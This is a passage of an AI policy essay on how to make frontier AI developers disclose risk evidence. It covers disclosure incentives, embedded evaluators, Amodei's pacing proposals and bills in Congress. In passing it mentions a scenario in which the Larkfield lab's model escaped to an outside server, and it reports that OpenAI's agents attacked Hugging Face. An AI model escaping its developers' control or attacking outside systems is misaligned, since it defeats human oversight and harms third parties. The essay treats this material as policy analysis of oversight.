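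Shoppers don't always treat a missing label as a bad sign. Before American law required nutrition labels in 1994, makers of low-fat salad dressing generally labeled their bottles, and many makers of fattier dressings didn't. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings lost sales once labels became compulsory. Some buyers had evidently not assumed that unlabeled dressings were high in fat, although every manufacturer could easily have measured it.

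In 1985, the accounting theorist Ronald Dye found that companies can hide bad evidence by staying silent. Other companies are silent because they have no evidence, and since they usually can't prove this, outsiders have trouble telling the two apart.

Suppose that 50 of 100 companies have no evidence. Their average risk is 5%. The other 50 have evidence, and they publish if their risk is below some cutoff *t* (in percent). The number that stay silent despite having evidence is 5(10 − *t*), and their average risk is (10 + *t*)/2. The public's estimate for a silent company is the average over both groups:

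[50 × 5 + 5(10 − *t*)(10 + *t*)/2] ÷ [50 + 5(10 − *t*)].

A company exactly at the cutoff looks equally risky whether it publishes or not, so this estimate must equal *t*. The equation simplifies to *t*² − 40*t* + 200 = 0, which gives *t* = 20 − √200, or about 5.9%.

Twenty-nine companies publish their evidence, and 21 withhold evidence of risks between 5.9% and 10%. The public estimates a 5.9% risk for every silent company, but the average risk among those 21 is 7.9%.

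If a share *q* of companies could plausibly have no evidence, the same reasoning gives a cutoff of *t* = 10/(1 + √*q*).

| Share of companies with no evidence | Cutoff for silence | Share of companies with evidence that hide it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.1% | 49% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 41% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 24% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 9% |

Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be weakest near the frontier, where a company's claim to have no evidence is most believable because nobody has built tests for the newest abilities yet. The hidden risks also grow with the stakes. If the possible risk ran from 0 to 40% and half of the companies had no evidence, companies whose evidence showed a risk above 23% would stay silent, and the risk they hid would average about 32%.

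These results rest on several assumptions:

- Companies can withhold evidence but can't fake it.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Having evidence is unrelated to how risky a company is.
- The public knows the range of risks and the share of companies without evidence, and reasons correctly from them.
- Every company wants to seem safe.

The last assumption is doubtful for AI, because alarming abilities may attract investors. If companies wanted to seem dangerous, those with evidence of a risk below about 4.1% would keep quiet. Publishing can also help a thief or a rival, which would make more companies stay silent. If the public reacts as shoppers do, it will be less suspicious of silence than the model assumes, so companies could hide even more. The 5.9% figure illustrates how the incentive works and isn't an estimate for any real company.

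### The reward for not knowing

The main objection to a law forcing companies to publish whatever they know is that it would give them a reason not to run tests or write their conclusions down.

Dye's example shows how this happens. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that tests in secret can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. On average it will look 4.1% risky, compared with 5.9% for a company that didn't test, so it gains by testing. If the law forces companies to publish every result, silence only means that a company hasn't tested, and the public assumes its risk is 5%. A company that tests will also look 5% risky on average, since it must publish bad results as well as good ones, so it gains nothing for the cost of the test. In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite found the same effect for ordinary products, in a model where buyers can't see whether a seller has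 tested.

For decades, a weakness of American chemicals law was that it required companies to report evidence of risk but not to test most chemicals. From 1976 a company had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency immediately if it obtained information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk. But the agency could generally order tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous or that exposure was substantial. By 2005 it had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews. Companies also didn't reliably report the information they already had. When the agency offered lower penalties in 1991 to companies that searched their files, they handed over roughly 10,000 reports.

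#### Mandatory assessment

The obvious remedy is to require testing as well as disclosure. Europe's chemicals law does this under the heading "No data, no market". An AI developer would have to assess each frontier model before the riskiest steps, including training and internal use as well as release. In Dye's example, if mandatory testing cut the share of companies without evidence from 50% to 10%, the share of informed companies that hide their results would fall from 41% to 24% even if publication stayed voluntary.

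A company can still choose easy tests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for Meta or xAI to game, or for Anthropic if it chose to. He points to Anthropic's separate framework for California's law, and relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Lawmakers could make deliberate ignorance harder by requiring a named executive to sign a short statement before each major training run. The statement would give the company's estimate of the chance of serious harm and list the dangers it hasn't tested for. American chief executives have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, which makes it harder for them to claim that nobody told them. At Larkfield, such a statement would have been due by 22 March.

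Governments can also reward companies for openness. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about governing models that companies use internally, suggests that a company could receive access to energy and help with security in exchange for transparency. This might persuade a company to report more, but a government that wants its power stations used may review those reports less strictly.

#### Measurable triggers

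A duty can also begin with a fact that a company can't avoid knowing, such as how much computing power it used, but the threshold is hard to choose. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, complains that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover any model trained with 10²⁵ calculations. Today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times more, so the rule would catch companies nowhere near the frontier. That is a good objection to a rule that blocks models, but a weaker one to a duty to file a short report, which a smaller company could meet without much trouble.

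Computing power is also a poor measure of danger, so lawmakers need capability thresholds too, and these are harder to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, found that OpenAI had specified how federal law would override state law far more fully than it had defined the thresholds, how to measure them or which institutions would do the assessing. A company that wanted regulation to look strict but constrain it little would leave those parts out, but they are also the hardest parts to write.

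#### Embedded evaluators

The third remedy is to embed outside reviewers in the company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's version, in which a team from outside organisations has permanent access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

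Embedded evaluators handle deliberate ignorance better than the other remedies because they don't depend on what the company chooses to write down. They can ask why a test never happened, or notice that the safety team has started discussing its results by phone. According to Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei conceded of Anthropic's long published reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

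Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same access at his company, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are already falling short of the commitment. They are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, in order to protect their intellectual property.

Even full access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will notice a problem. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had inspectors on site for years while acid ate a football-sized hole into its reactor's lid. Workers found it in 2002, when only a thin steel lining remained. People who spend years inside one company may also start to think like its staff, and American nuclear inspectors normally have to leave a plant after seven years.

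AI evaluators should rotate too. Like the outside readers of withheld material, they need to be independent of the company and free to criticise it in public, including for declining to test something. An evaluator who reports only to the company's executives informs them but doesn't help anyone else.

### Amodei's two essays

The most detailed proposal by the head of a frontier developer is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued in September that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, partly because it now helps to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He asked for three remedies: embedded evaluators at each frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with China.

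Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned this into five principles for legislation. Hot Air summarises them in some detail, and Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives a more neutral account:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents publicly, but can give sensitive material to evaluators or regulators without publishing it.
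2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or organisations they license test the models, and the government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company admits them. They come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. *A speed limit.* A significantly more capable model can't help to improve future models until 60 to 90 days have passed.
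5. *Pacing.* A qualified agency sets capability thresholds, and blocks models that cross them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Of the five dimensions, these principles would mostly raise speed, outside checking and the number of recipients. Larkfield would have to finish its assessment before training began on 22 March, and its evaluators could read the assessment. The public might still hear nothing until a copy of the model appeared on an outside server in June, because the principle on risk assessment requires the company to disclose incidents but lets it keep sensitive material confidential. Requiring a public notice before training would inform the public earlier without exposing anything dangerous.

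Mathur reports that Amodei doesn't think voluntary promises are enough, since one careless company could endanger everyone. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety projects. The 18,000 figure is not very informative, because readers can't tell how many of the problems were serious.

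Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the essay met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, who says nothing in them would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulating one model at a time can't work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do. They say companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

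Westover and Sheffield's objection is the most serious one for disclosure, because if nobody can reliably measure the danger, a published pass mark may mislead people more than publishing nothing would. This possibility strengthens Cotra's case for publishing the evidence, and developers should also list the dangers nobody tested for.

Other critics suspect Anthropic's motives. Hot Air argues that the organisations qualified to evaluate AI companies have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company would in effect be sending its friends to audit its competitors. Much of the article is insinuation, and it offers little evidence that any evaluator has been lenient with Anthropic. METR, for one, published criticisms of Anthropic. But the field is small, so a licensing law should require evaluators to declare who funds them.

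### The bills in Congress

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked most of the essay but thinks Anthropic should be judged by its lobbying. He wrote on X, according to Common Dreams, that the company had supported only one federal bill, which did none of the sensible things Amodei describes. That bill, an October 2026 draft, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent.

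The imminence condition affects disclosure as well as blocking, because a government that must prove imminent harm needs evidence from the company, which has a strong incentive not to produce it. Because the draft would have displaced so much state law, Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. He describes it as a variation on an existing bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others.

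The Frontier Act would improve on California's law in at least one way, by requiring a developer to report within 72 hours if it lost control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. Larkfield could no longer avoid reporting by arguing that its escaped model had done no damage. But the duty to report would still begin in June, after the escape.

Anthropic had taken a different position in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of them. The company also wanted fines that rise with repeated violations and depend on a developer's worldwide revenue, and it wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei accepted in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the October draft better. In his November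 essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Bullock proposes a fair test of his sincerity, which is to write the bill that the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Officials would still need disclosure to know which models were approaching the limit, and the companies building them would have even more reason to withhold that information.

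None of these bills will pass easily. In the new Congress, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so supporters would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

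Wiblin thinks majorities that large might exist for protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. Modest measures also seem to have the best chance of passing, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Incident reporting is worth having, but it would not require Larkfield to tell anyone what its leaders believed on 1 March.
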